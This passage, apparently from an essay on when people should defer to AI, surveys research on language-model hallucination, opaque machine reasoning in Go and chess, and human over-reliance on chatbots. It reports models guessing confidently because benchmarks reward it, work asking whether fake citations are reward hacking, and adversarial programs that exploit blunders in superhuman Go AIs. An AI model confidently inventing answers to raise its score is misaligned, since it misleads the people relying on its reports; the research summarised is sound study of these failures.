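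4. So if 20% of the birthday statements appear once, the model will make up about 20% of the birthdays it states, and nearly all of those will be wrong.

Their theorem gives the minimum error rate as

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of training facts that appear once, $W$ is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ measures how far the model departs from a weak form of calibration. If $s$ is 20%, $N$ is a billion and $\delta$ is zero, the minimum is about 19%.

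These errors concern people who are missing from the training text, so a model that retained every training fact perfectly would still have about this error rate. The facts that appear once are used to estimate how many such people there are, and the errors are not necessarily about those facts. More text helps if it covers the missing people, but a larger collection also includes more people who are mentioned only once.

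The birthday result is a special case of a broader theorem about a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The model accepts every statement whose probability is above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge statements on this test, minus some corrections. This explains why models spell well, since valid spellings share patterns that a model can learn, but invent dates such as birthdays, which have no such patterns.

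Hallucination is still avoidable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and replied "I don't know" to any question not on it would never hallucinate. The theorem covers models straight out of pretraining, which developers then train further to behave better.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame grading for the hallucinations that survive this further training. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the team examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only a little.

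OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the rest. A leaderboard that counted only right answers would rank o4-mini higher.

As a remedy, the team proposes deducting points for mistakes and stating the penalty in the question. If a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points, answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $t$. With a penalty of 3 points, that chance must be above 75%.

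Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version that appeared in *Nature*, tried this on four leading models and SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and withholds its answer unless it judges the two to be consistent. These percentages follow from the scores they published for the ordinary version of the questions:

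| | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered the share of right answers for all four, so a developer who cared only about that share would leave it out. When the questions came with a stated penalty of 3 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by declining every question.

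### Is the grading really to blame?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this explanation. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns which tokens tend to occur together. They argue that it therefore has no representation of what it does and doesn't know, so no reward could teach it when not to answer. In their view, only an outside program that checks each claim against a trusted database can eliminate hallucinations, and they report that such a program blocked every false answer in their tests.

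That result supports outside checking where a trusted database exists, but it doesn't show that nothing else works. The SimpleQA figures also count against the strong form of Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim. Although gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half the questions, it got nearly as many right as o4-mini, so it presumably declined mostly those it would have got wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov regard refusals as just another learned pattern of words, but such a pattern still helps people decide whether to believe an answer if it tracks the model's errors.

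*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a narrower criticism. Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentive as causes of hallucination but don't separate the two by experiment, so their analysis doesn't show how much hallucination better grading would prevent. Better grading also has limits. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) proves that when facts follow no pattern and a model stores only a little information about each, it can't keep recalling a fixed share of them while its rate of false claims falls towards zero. A stricter threshold for answering therefore reduces false claims only by making the model recall fewer facts. An essay in The Conversation adds that estimating uncertainty takes extra computation, which is a commercial obstacle. The safeguard in the table, for instance, runs the model three times for each question.

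The link with rarity is looser in practice than in the theorem. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) examined models that assign standard codes to medical terms, and found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a concept was and how often models invented a code for it. But it measured how common concepts were in hospital discharge summaries, which may be a poor guide to how often their codes appear in training text. Kalai and colleagues concede a similar exception. Web pages, CVs and reference lists mention the same publications repeatedly, so few should appear only once, yet models are notorious for inventing references. They suggest this is because a neural network stores titles less well than a database does.

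### Ten documents or one

Repetition makes a claim easier for a model to recall, but doesn't make it true. Goldman's point about disciples applies to documents too. If ten independent sources each favour a claim 3 to 1, which is a ratio of 3 in his terms, the ratios multiply:

$$3^{10} = 59{,}049$$

Someone who began at even odds should now be more than 99.99% sure. If nine of the ten copied the first, they add no evidence, and she should stay at 3 to 1, or 75%. If the ten come from two independent originals, the odds are 9 to 1, or 90%.

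A machine that has stored ten thousand documents on a subject may hold very little evidence about it if most of them repeat the same few sources. Newspapers reprint agency reports, websites copy encyclopaedia entries, and people repeat what they read there. Pretraining fits a model to how often a statement occurs, even when the occurrences are copies, so a popular mistake can get a higher probability than a correction published once. Later training removes some common misconceptions, but only if the developers or the people they employ recognise them.

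The same caution applies to an answer that lists its sources. Three citations would give odds of 27 to 1 if they were independent, but only 3 to 1 if they all relied on the same press release. A reader can sometimes tell which is true by checking where each author got the information. A model could do this too, probably faster, but a list of links doesn't show whether it did.

### What nobody wrote down

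All three stores hold records, but many facts are never recorded. A patient knows when her pain began and whether she took the tablets. A villager knows that the bridge flooded this morning. A nurse may see that a man looks worse than he did yesterday but be unable to describe the difference. The weights contain nothing from after the training text was collected, and a search can find a recent event only once someone has published it. The model may also lack access to private records.

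A person who knows far less than a machine overall can still have evidence that the machine lacks. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) questioned 29 models about his own life and could recognise errors that a stranger would have had to investigate. Most people could run a similar test with questions about their street, job or family, although a model's mistakes about an obscure person are a poor guide to its accuracy on chemistry.

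A person can often supply the missing evidence by typing it into the context window. That works less well than it sounds. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, describe an experiment in which laypeople used leading models to identify medical conditions from written scenarios. They did so less often than the models alone, and no better than people who used their ordinary resources. One likely reason is that people don't know which details a model needs. (How to weigh evidence that she can't pass on against the machine's verdict is a separate question.)

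### Sources that few people open

Citations let readers check a machine's memory against the original documents, but few readers do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to those pages, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They were also more likely to end their browsing session on a page with a summary than on one without (26% against 16%).

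The comparison doesn't prove that the summaries caused the difference, because Google shows them more often for long searches and for questions. Pew also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so a few users may have seen something else. Many searches are too trivial to be worth checking. According to Search Engine Roundtable, a site that covers the search industry, Google's executives dispute studies of this kind, but the company hasn't released its own click data to site owners. Still, the 1% is so low that even a large correction would leave most cited sources unopened.

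Readers who do open the sources often find that they don't support the claim. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, compared models' medical answers with the pages they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support in the cited source, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC (2025), in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, had journalists assess about 3,000 answers that four popular assistants gave to questions about the news. The journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of them, such as missing or misleading attributions. Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced, and an unsupported statement can still be true. Even so, a link is weak evidence that the cited source supports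 the claim.

Citations may still do some good. In a review of experiments on how people use AI advice, Blanchard and colleagues report that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources, probably because sources make checking easier. Explanations without sources could increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. General warnings had weak and mixed effects. In one experiment, medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who didn't. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, since they give people some idea of which answers to check.

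## Machines that reason further than people can follow

Opening a cited source helps a reader only if she can see how the conclusion follows from it. Under step 3 of the argument for deference, a machine is an analyst expert, like a chess master who sees more than a beginner does in the same board. Chess programs now have the same advantage over the masters.

Speed is the simplest source of this advantage. A computer can carry out a billion steps in a second. A person could follow any one of them, but at one step a second she would need almost 32 years to get through them all.

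A machine can also *search* more widely. If a chess player has about 30 legal moves at each turn, there are about $30^6$, or 729 million, ways for the next six turns to go. Programs skip most of these but still examine far more than a person can. A player can play through the line that a program predicts will follow its recommended move, but this doesn't show her why the move is best, because the recommendation also depends on all the lines that the program examined and rejected.

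Better *inference* means extracting more information from each position. A strong player can often see at a glance who is winning. A trained network makes the same sort of judgement by using multiplication and addition to turn the position into a single number, which may be more accurate than the player's impression. Even when she has only one position to examine, she can't tell from it what the network responded to.

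### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers call reasoning that a person can't retrace *epistemically opaque*. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". The relevant elements are roughly those that bear on whether the result is justified. Opacity depends on the person, because a step that one mathematician needs to see may be trivial to another. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of these elements. Humphreys thinks that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to people, because the calculations are too fast and complex for any group of humans to reproduce.

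Sometimes a machine's reasoning is hard to follow only because it has too many steps. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer that checked more than a thousand configurations. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) discusses the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko's description of this proof as unsurveyable, meaning that mathematicians can't check it by hand. But they understand what the computer was checking, and with more time or helpers they could check more of it.

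Beisbart argues that there is more to opacity than this. He counts a method as opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise. Humphreys himself quotes an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of data, and nobody could find temperature or turbulence in it without already having those concepts. Similarly, someone could work through a small network's arithmetic correctly by hand and still not know what the network had detected about the position. Extra time doesn't help when a step corresponds to no human concept. The person would have to learn the concept, if people can learn it at all.

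Opacity alone is a poor reason to disbelieve a machine. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that many processes in people's brains are opaque to them in Humphreys's sense. A grandmaster who recognises a good move at a glance can't list the steps either. But people have long experience of where human intuition goes wrong, and much less of where networks go wrong.

### Move 37

Board games offer the clearest comparison of human and machine reasoning, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game became the standard example of superhuman reasoning.

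AlphaGo arrived at its moves roughly as follows:

1. Its *policy network*, which had learned from thousands of games between experts, estimated how likely a strong human was to play each possible move.
2. Its *value network* predicted the winner from a position. As Google DeepMind explains, the program had improved by playing thousands of games against versions of itself.
3. During a game, it searched through sequences of moves and replies. It began with moves that the policy network thought likely, but gave more attention to any move that kept leading to good positions.
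4. It played the move that had received the most attention by the end of the search.

According to an exhibit on Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would choose move 37. This is the program's own estimate, but it shows that imitating experts can't explain the move. The search and the value network outweighed that low probability. The program's makers couldn't have predicted the move either. One of them, quoted in Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, said they had no idea what moves it would come up with.

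The move was a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth. *Move 37*, a web page about the game, explains that in classical theory the fifth line was too high for taking territory and too low for building influence. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating live, thought the move was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, called it "not a human move". According to *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017), Lee took 15 minutes to reply, and commentators were soon calling the move beautiful and creative. Lee said it changed his mind about AlphaGo, which he had thought merely calculated probabilities.

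The later praise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts who gave it already knew or suspected that AlphaGo was winning. AlphaGo's win doesn't prove that the move was good either, since a player can win despite a mistake. The match does show that AlphaGo was the better player, and that at least one leading professional rejected a move his colleagues later admired.

### Teaching a machine's ideas to world champions

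If experts could come to appreciate move 37, perhaps they could learn other ideas that only machines have. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried this with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess only by playing itself. Thomas McGrath and colleagues had already shown, in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, that many human chess concepts could be predicted from its network's internal activity. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that humans didn't have.

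They began with positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed. The stronger version was 75 rating points ahead, enough to score about 61% against the weaker one. For each position, the team compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had examined and rejected. Inside the network, a position becomes a list of thousands of numbers. The team looked for a set of weights $v$, most of them zero, that satisfied

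$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ is the list for the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ the list for a rejected one. In other words, the weights pick out something that the preferred line has more of throughout. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is the other way round.) Schut and colleagues call such a $v$ a concept.

To find which of these concepts were useful, the team took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom agreed with the final version on positions of the relevant type, trained it on a few examples, and tested it on others. They kept a concept only if the earlier version learned more from these examples than from random positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept only those they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

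One puzzle illustrates a surviving concept. A grandmaster moved White's bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, so that Black would push a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. In the line that follows, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. This is normally a bad trade, but it works here because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king. White would be losing without that advance. Each move is easy to follow, but few players would think of combining them.

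Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the test. Each solved puzzles on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

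Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two. If the teaching had no effect and changes in either direction were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be improvements about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would be stronger evidence, but an ordinary standard error calculated from the published counts would be at least 0.3.

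The team calls the study a proof of concept and concedes that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied other AlphaZero positions would have helped to rule this out, but the study included such a comparison only for early versions of AlphaZero. A puzzle counted as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with the machine, not success against opponents.

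Even if the gains are real, the players who made them were among the best in the world and still missed more than half of the new puzzles. Schut and colleagues admit that their descriptions of the concepts may be incomplete. So a person might learn to use a machine's idea without being able to state it, and most people who rely on a chess program couldn't even learn to use the idea.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap inside another network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers matched human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in the deeper layers this fell to 50–65%. The deeper layers may use alien concepts, or they may hold familiar ones in a form that the test couldn't detect. The network's skill is also narrow, dropping towards amateur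 level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

### Beaten by a bad player

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a much worse weakness in KataGo, a leading Go program. They trained adversary programs purely to beat it, and these won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The adversaries won by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs that the adversaries had never trained against. It is simple enough for skilled people to carry out without a computer's help, as one of the team, a strong amateur, did.

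KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by adding examples of the attack to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers then trained a new adversary that won 65% of its games against a version from December 2023. The developer added examples of that attack too, and another adversary won 56% of its games against a version from May 2024. The researchers think the extra training made attacks harder and perhaps narrowed their range, but it didn't remove the weakness.

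KataGo lost these last games although it was searching 16 times as many positions as in the 65% test. Extra speed and breadth evidently gave limited protection against a flaw in its inferences.

This test is unfair in one respect, because the adversaries could train against KataGo for as long as it took to find a weakness. A player who wasn't looking for the weakness would be unlikely to find it by chance, and KataGo remains far better than people at ordinary Go. But anyone who knew the method could make KataGo repeat its errors in these games again and again.

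The finding is also a problem for one of Lange's conditions for deference, that a claim should fall within the domain in which people have validated the system. KataGo lost at the game it was built for, on an ordinary board, which by any natural description was inside its domain. One could restrict the validated domain to positions that arise in normal play, but nobody had a reason to do so until Wang's team found the weakness.

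### Solved exams and unsolved problems

General-purpose language models are now comparably uneven in mathematics. The research organisation Epoch AI compiled FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4.

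In the same month, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested a pre-release version of Astra on 68 unsolved conjectures. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects questions posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult. The model had one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Astra succeeded on two, while four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded on none.

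Two out of 68 is still a remarkable score, since no mathematician had solved any of these problems. It may understate the model's ability, because a correct argument can be very hard work to write in Lean. The gap between this score and 97.6% mainly shows how much scores depend on the choice of questions. Experts had written the Tier 4 problems to have answers, whereas nobody knew whether any known method could solve the open problems.

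Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, and three others at least once. It solved none of the remaining 56 in a total of 172 attempts. Over all 61 conjectures, Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%. If each attempt had had a 7% chance of success, a set of six attempts would all succeed about once in seven million times. The average is therefore a bad guide to Astra's chances on any one of these problems, even though an expert had selected them all as hard.

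Some of the results overturned what Erdős had believed. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, every choice of numbers gives a different sum. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest member of any set of $n$ whole numbers with this property must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra found that no such fraction exists. Bloom later recast the argument in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, because he found this more natural. So an argument that no one understands at first can become clear to an expert who works on it, though Bloom and Adamczewski say that mathematicians haven't yet properly digested the proofs.

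A list of what a model can't do may be wrong within weeks. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, many of them in a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI had released that month. Astra had failed on at least 12 of the 17 in September. The count isn't comparable with the score of two, because it includes solutions by anyone, at any cost and with any amount of human help. Developers' announcements also tend to leave out failures. When OpenAI presented ten other results in August, eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted that the company acknowledged failing on other major problems but hadn't said how many.

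### From better on average to right in this case

The earlier example of a machine that is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a person who is right on 70% can hide this sort of unevenness. Suppose the machine is right on 98% of nine tenths of the questions and only 18% of the remaining tenth, while the person is right on 70% of both:

$$0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.18 = 0.90$$

If a person could recognise the tenth of questions on which the machine does badly and rely on her own judgement there, she would be right 95% of the time instead of 90%. She is more reliable than the machine on those questions, even though it reasons better overall.

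A person who can't tell whether her question is among the tenth that the machine handles badly may have to rely on its average performance. That average must be measured on questions like the ones people actually bring, and people may consult a machine most when a case is unusual. The mismatch can be worse in Go, where an opponent can steer every game into positions the machine plays badly.

The bad tenth is hard to recognise when people can't follow the machine's reasoning. An expert can sometimes see where an argument fails if she can follow it. Otherwise she has only her sense that the answer looks wrong. Redmond had that sense about move 37, and a professional watching KataGo blunder would have it too. How much it should count depends on how often the machine's strange moves are good. In KataGo's ordinary games against people, a move that looks like a mistake is probably a good one that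 the spectator doesn't understand, but it may well be a real mistake if the opponent knows the attack.

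## How people come to treat a machine as an oracle

Someone who thinks that a machine's answer looks wrong at least has a doubt to weigh. Often people have no doubt at all, because they decided that the machine was the better judge before they asked the question. A plausible path to that state runs like this:

1. A person sees signs of competence, such as a fluent answer or news of a program beating a champion.
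2. She concludes that the machine knows better than she does.
3. She extends this belief to subjects on which she has no evidence that it is any good.
4. She checks its answers less.
5. She notices fewer of its errors, so nothing disturbs her belief that it knows better.

Different experiments test different parts of this path. They show fairly clearly that people accept too many wrong answers, but much less clearly why.

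### Signs of superiority

People often trust a machine before they have any evidence of their own about it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer puzzles about physics, logic and probability, discuss some of them with an adviser, and then answer again. In one of the four experiments, the adviser was a language model for some participants and another person for the rest. Participants went along with the model 83% of the time and with the person 65%, though part of that gap may be due to the model giving better arguments rather than to trust. Across the experiments, participants relied heavily on language models from the earliest conversations, and relied on them less only after seeing that the advice was wrong.

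In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave everyone the same advice and changed only its stated source. In one experiment, people estimated a stranger's weight from a photograph, saw a second estimate and could then revise their own. On average they moved 45% of the way towards the second estimate if they believed it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they believed it came from other people. This preference for algorithmic advice is called algorithm appreciation, after the paper. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a related result by Klingbeil, Gruetzner and Schreck, who found that just knowing that advice came from an AI could make people rely on it too much, even against their own interests.

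Language models offer more persuasive signs of competence than a label. Many write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, which developers call a chain of thought, and chat programs often show users these steps or a summary. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this display encourages deference. A program that writes "I initially assumed X, but now I doubt it" resembles a person thinking aloud, so users come to believe that it thinks. This belief isn't enough to make them defer, since people think too, and few would ask a random person to calculate a drug dose. But users also bring an older belief that machines are precise, objective and free of human error. Together, these beliefs make the program seem like a thinker without human weaknesses, and users accept its verdict instead of weighing the evidence themselves.

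Lack and colleagues did not test this argument by comparing users who saw the reasoning with users who didn't, and they concede that evidence from everyday use is largely anecdotal. The medical studies they cite fit the argument, though. In one, participants saw an AI system's explanations contradict known medical facts, and some concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, on skin disease, laypeople who saw explanations became more likely to accept the AI's mistakes, while experienced doctors resisted them better. If that pattern is general, displayed reasoning most influences the people least able to judge it.

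Some people describe machines in openly religious terms. In *Blessed by the algorithm*, the anthropologist Beth Singler (2020) studied Twitter posts that used that phrase, for instance when a recommendation system had brought the poster good music or a bigger audience. It is hard to know how many of the posters were joking. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, by Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright (2023), reports eight experiments with 2,462 people. Participants prompted to think about God were more willing to consider an AI's recommendations, apparently because the thought made them feel small and reminded them of human fallibility. This suggests that people can come to prefer a machine by thinking less of human judgement, without learning anything new about the machine, but it doesn't show that they mistake AI for a god.

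### From facts to personal questions

Lack and colleagues use the term *fallacy of composition* for inferring that a machine is competent in general because it succeeds at a narrow task. A program that is good at finding pneumonia on chest scans may be poor at recognising rarer diseases on the same scans. The inference is often reasonable for people, because a doctor who reads scans well has usually had years of general medical training, whereas the program may have learned only to detect pneumonia.

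An even longer step leads from questions that have a right answer to questions such as whether to leave a partner. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, measured how often people ask language models to settle personal matters for them. They sorted messages into eight roles that a user can give the model, two for each of four tasks:

| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
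| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: says what a friend's message means | Contextualizer: offers several ways to read it |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: says whether the user is being unreasonable | Deliberator: sets out how different people might see it |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: picks a plan for the evening | Strategist: lists options for the evening |
| Writing to someone | Ghost-writer: decides what to say and writes it | Editor: improves the user's own draft |

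The study records what people ask for, but not whether they believe or follow the answer. Someone who asks a friend "Should I quit my job?" may well ignore the reply. The ghost-writer role is also very broad. It includes asking a model to write a message cancelling dinner, which hardly counts as deference.

The team used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to sort the messages. They began with two public collections, WildChat and ThoughtTrace. They took 60,376 messages sent in 2023 and 2024 from WildChat, while ThoughtTrace has 8,526 prompts and responses from 2026. Only 18% of the messages in WildChat and 38% in ThoughtTrace fitted any of the eight roles. Among those about understanding or judging, more than 90% asked the model for a verdict. Messages about choosing or writing were split roughly evenly between the oracle roles and the alternatives. In ThoughtTrace, men, people under 34 and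 people who used AI at least weekly gave the model an oracle role more often than others did.

In WildChat, requests for interpretations and moral judgements grew over time as a share of personal questions, while requests for options fell. But as a share of all messages, only the growth in requests for interpretations was statistically significant.

Public collections may be a poor guide to what people ask in private, so the team also recruited 52 Americans who uploaded their own ChatGPT or Claude histories. These contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Measured by quarter, the share of personal questions that gave the model an oracle role rose over time, with a correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean a perfectly straight rise). Requests for decisions and interpretations grew most consistently.

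That figure makes the trend look more certain than it is. Oracle use rose from 7.3% to 13.0% of all the donors' messages, but the correlation was only 0.42, which could easily be chance (p = 0.11). The earliest period had 82 messages from three people, while the latest had 23,714 from all 52. Some of the rise may therefore reflect who had started using these programs rather than a change in anyone's habits. The team also selected donors who already used AI regularly for personal matters, so their rates are weak evidence about the general public.

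The donors knew surprisingly little about how they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named the role they gave the model most often, while random guesses among the eight roles would have been right for six or seven. Decision-maker was the most common role in their histories, but as a group they ranked it fourth. They ranked deliberator second, although it came second to last. Errors by the sorting model may explain some of these mismatches, since the human experts who checked its labels disagreed with them on up to 30% of messages. But nearly all the donors accepted the analysis as accurate, and 35 expressed surprise. One had not realised that AI was telling them what to think or do "66% of the time". Afterwards, 23 donors said they used AI more than they would like and 25 said they used it about the right amount.

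Cheng and colleagues then looked for causes in an experiment with 520 people, each of whom discussed a personal decision with a partner. Some knew the partner was an AI, while others believed a language model playing a person was another participant. Participants who knew their partner was an AI gave it an oracle role in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% in the other group. The team takes this as a sign that people's beliefs about AI lead them to use it as an oracle.

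The participants' opening messages cast doubt on that reading. They wrote these before the partner had said anything, so only their beliefs could have made the two groups' messages differ. In the AI group, 29.7% of opening messages asked for a verdict, compared with 26.4% in the other group, a gap small enough to be chance. The team acknowledges that much of the later difference may therefore have come from how the partner talked. Although the AI group asked for more verdicts, they did not change their minds more about the decision or rate their partner as more trustworthy, so there is no sign that they deferred more.

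Cheng and colleagues suggest that people use AI as an oracle because it seems both warm and competent, but they report evidence only for warmth, and that evidence is a correlation. Before the conversation, they asked participants in the AI group for a metaphor that described AI, and a language model rated the metaphors for warmth and positivity. Participants whose metaphors were warmer by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) had 55% higher odds of asking for at least one verdict. Those whose metaphors were more positive by the same amount had 34% higher odds. The team didn't report a test of whether people who consider AI especially competent use it as an oracle most, which we would expect if people turn to machines because they think machines know more. For personal questions, at least, thinking of the machine as kind may matter as much as thinking of it as clever.

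The machine's behaviour also seems to matter. Cheng and colleagues analysed 95,405 messages from an earlier three-week experiment that randomly assigned 1,015 people to a chatbot that agreed with them, one that contradicted them, or one that did neither. Oracle use made up 5.4% of messages to the agreeable chatbot, 5.5% to the contrary one and 4.4% to the balanced one. It also rose over the three weeks among users of the agreeable chatbot. The balanced chatbot's rate was lower than the other two by only about one message in a hundred, but random assignment makes this difference better evidence of a cause than the metaphors are.

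Developers could change this behaviour. Models gave fewer verdicts when Cheng and colleagues told them that the user wanted to work the matter out alone. When the leading commercial models had to infer the user's goal, they inferred about half the time that the user wanted a fast answer. People in a further test preferred the answers that gave a verdict, but chose the less directive ones when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. A developer who trains a model on people's immediate preferences is therefore likely to produce one that gives verdicts. The team did not measure whether this harms anyone.

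### Accepting a wrong answer

When a question has a right answer, researchers can measure deference more directly by making the machine give a wrong one. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists assessed about 80% of the mammograms correctly and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for the least experienced and 46% for the most experienced.

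Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, as when someone uses a calculator for a sum but stays in charge of the problem. Their three main experiments used puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

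In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. They opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they opened it and its answer was wrong, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time.

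That last figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the mistake that many people would have made without it. People working alone were wrong on 54% of the puzzles, and people with a misleading chatbot available were wrong on 68.5%, a difference of about 14 points. They opened the chatbot on 53% of those puzzles. If it made no difference on the others, it must have raised the error rate by about 27 points where they did consult it:

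$$\frac{68.5 - 54.2}{0.528} \approx 27$$

This is still a large effect, but it is about a third of what the 79.8% suggests.

It is also hard to say how much of this was surrender. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, and point out that most experiments measure only reliance. A participant who studied the chatbot's explanation carefully and mistakenly agreed with it would count as having surrendered. Accepting the answer may also have been a sensible policy, because ChatGPT usually solves such puzzles and participants couldn't have known that the experimenters had interfered with it. Even the sabotaged version raised their average score slightly, to about 51% correct, though they couldn't reliably spot its wrong answers.

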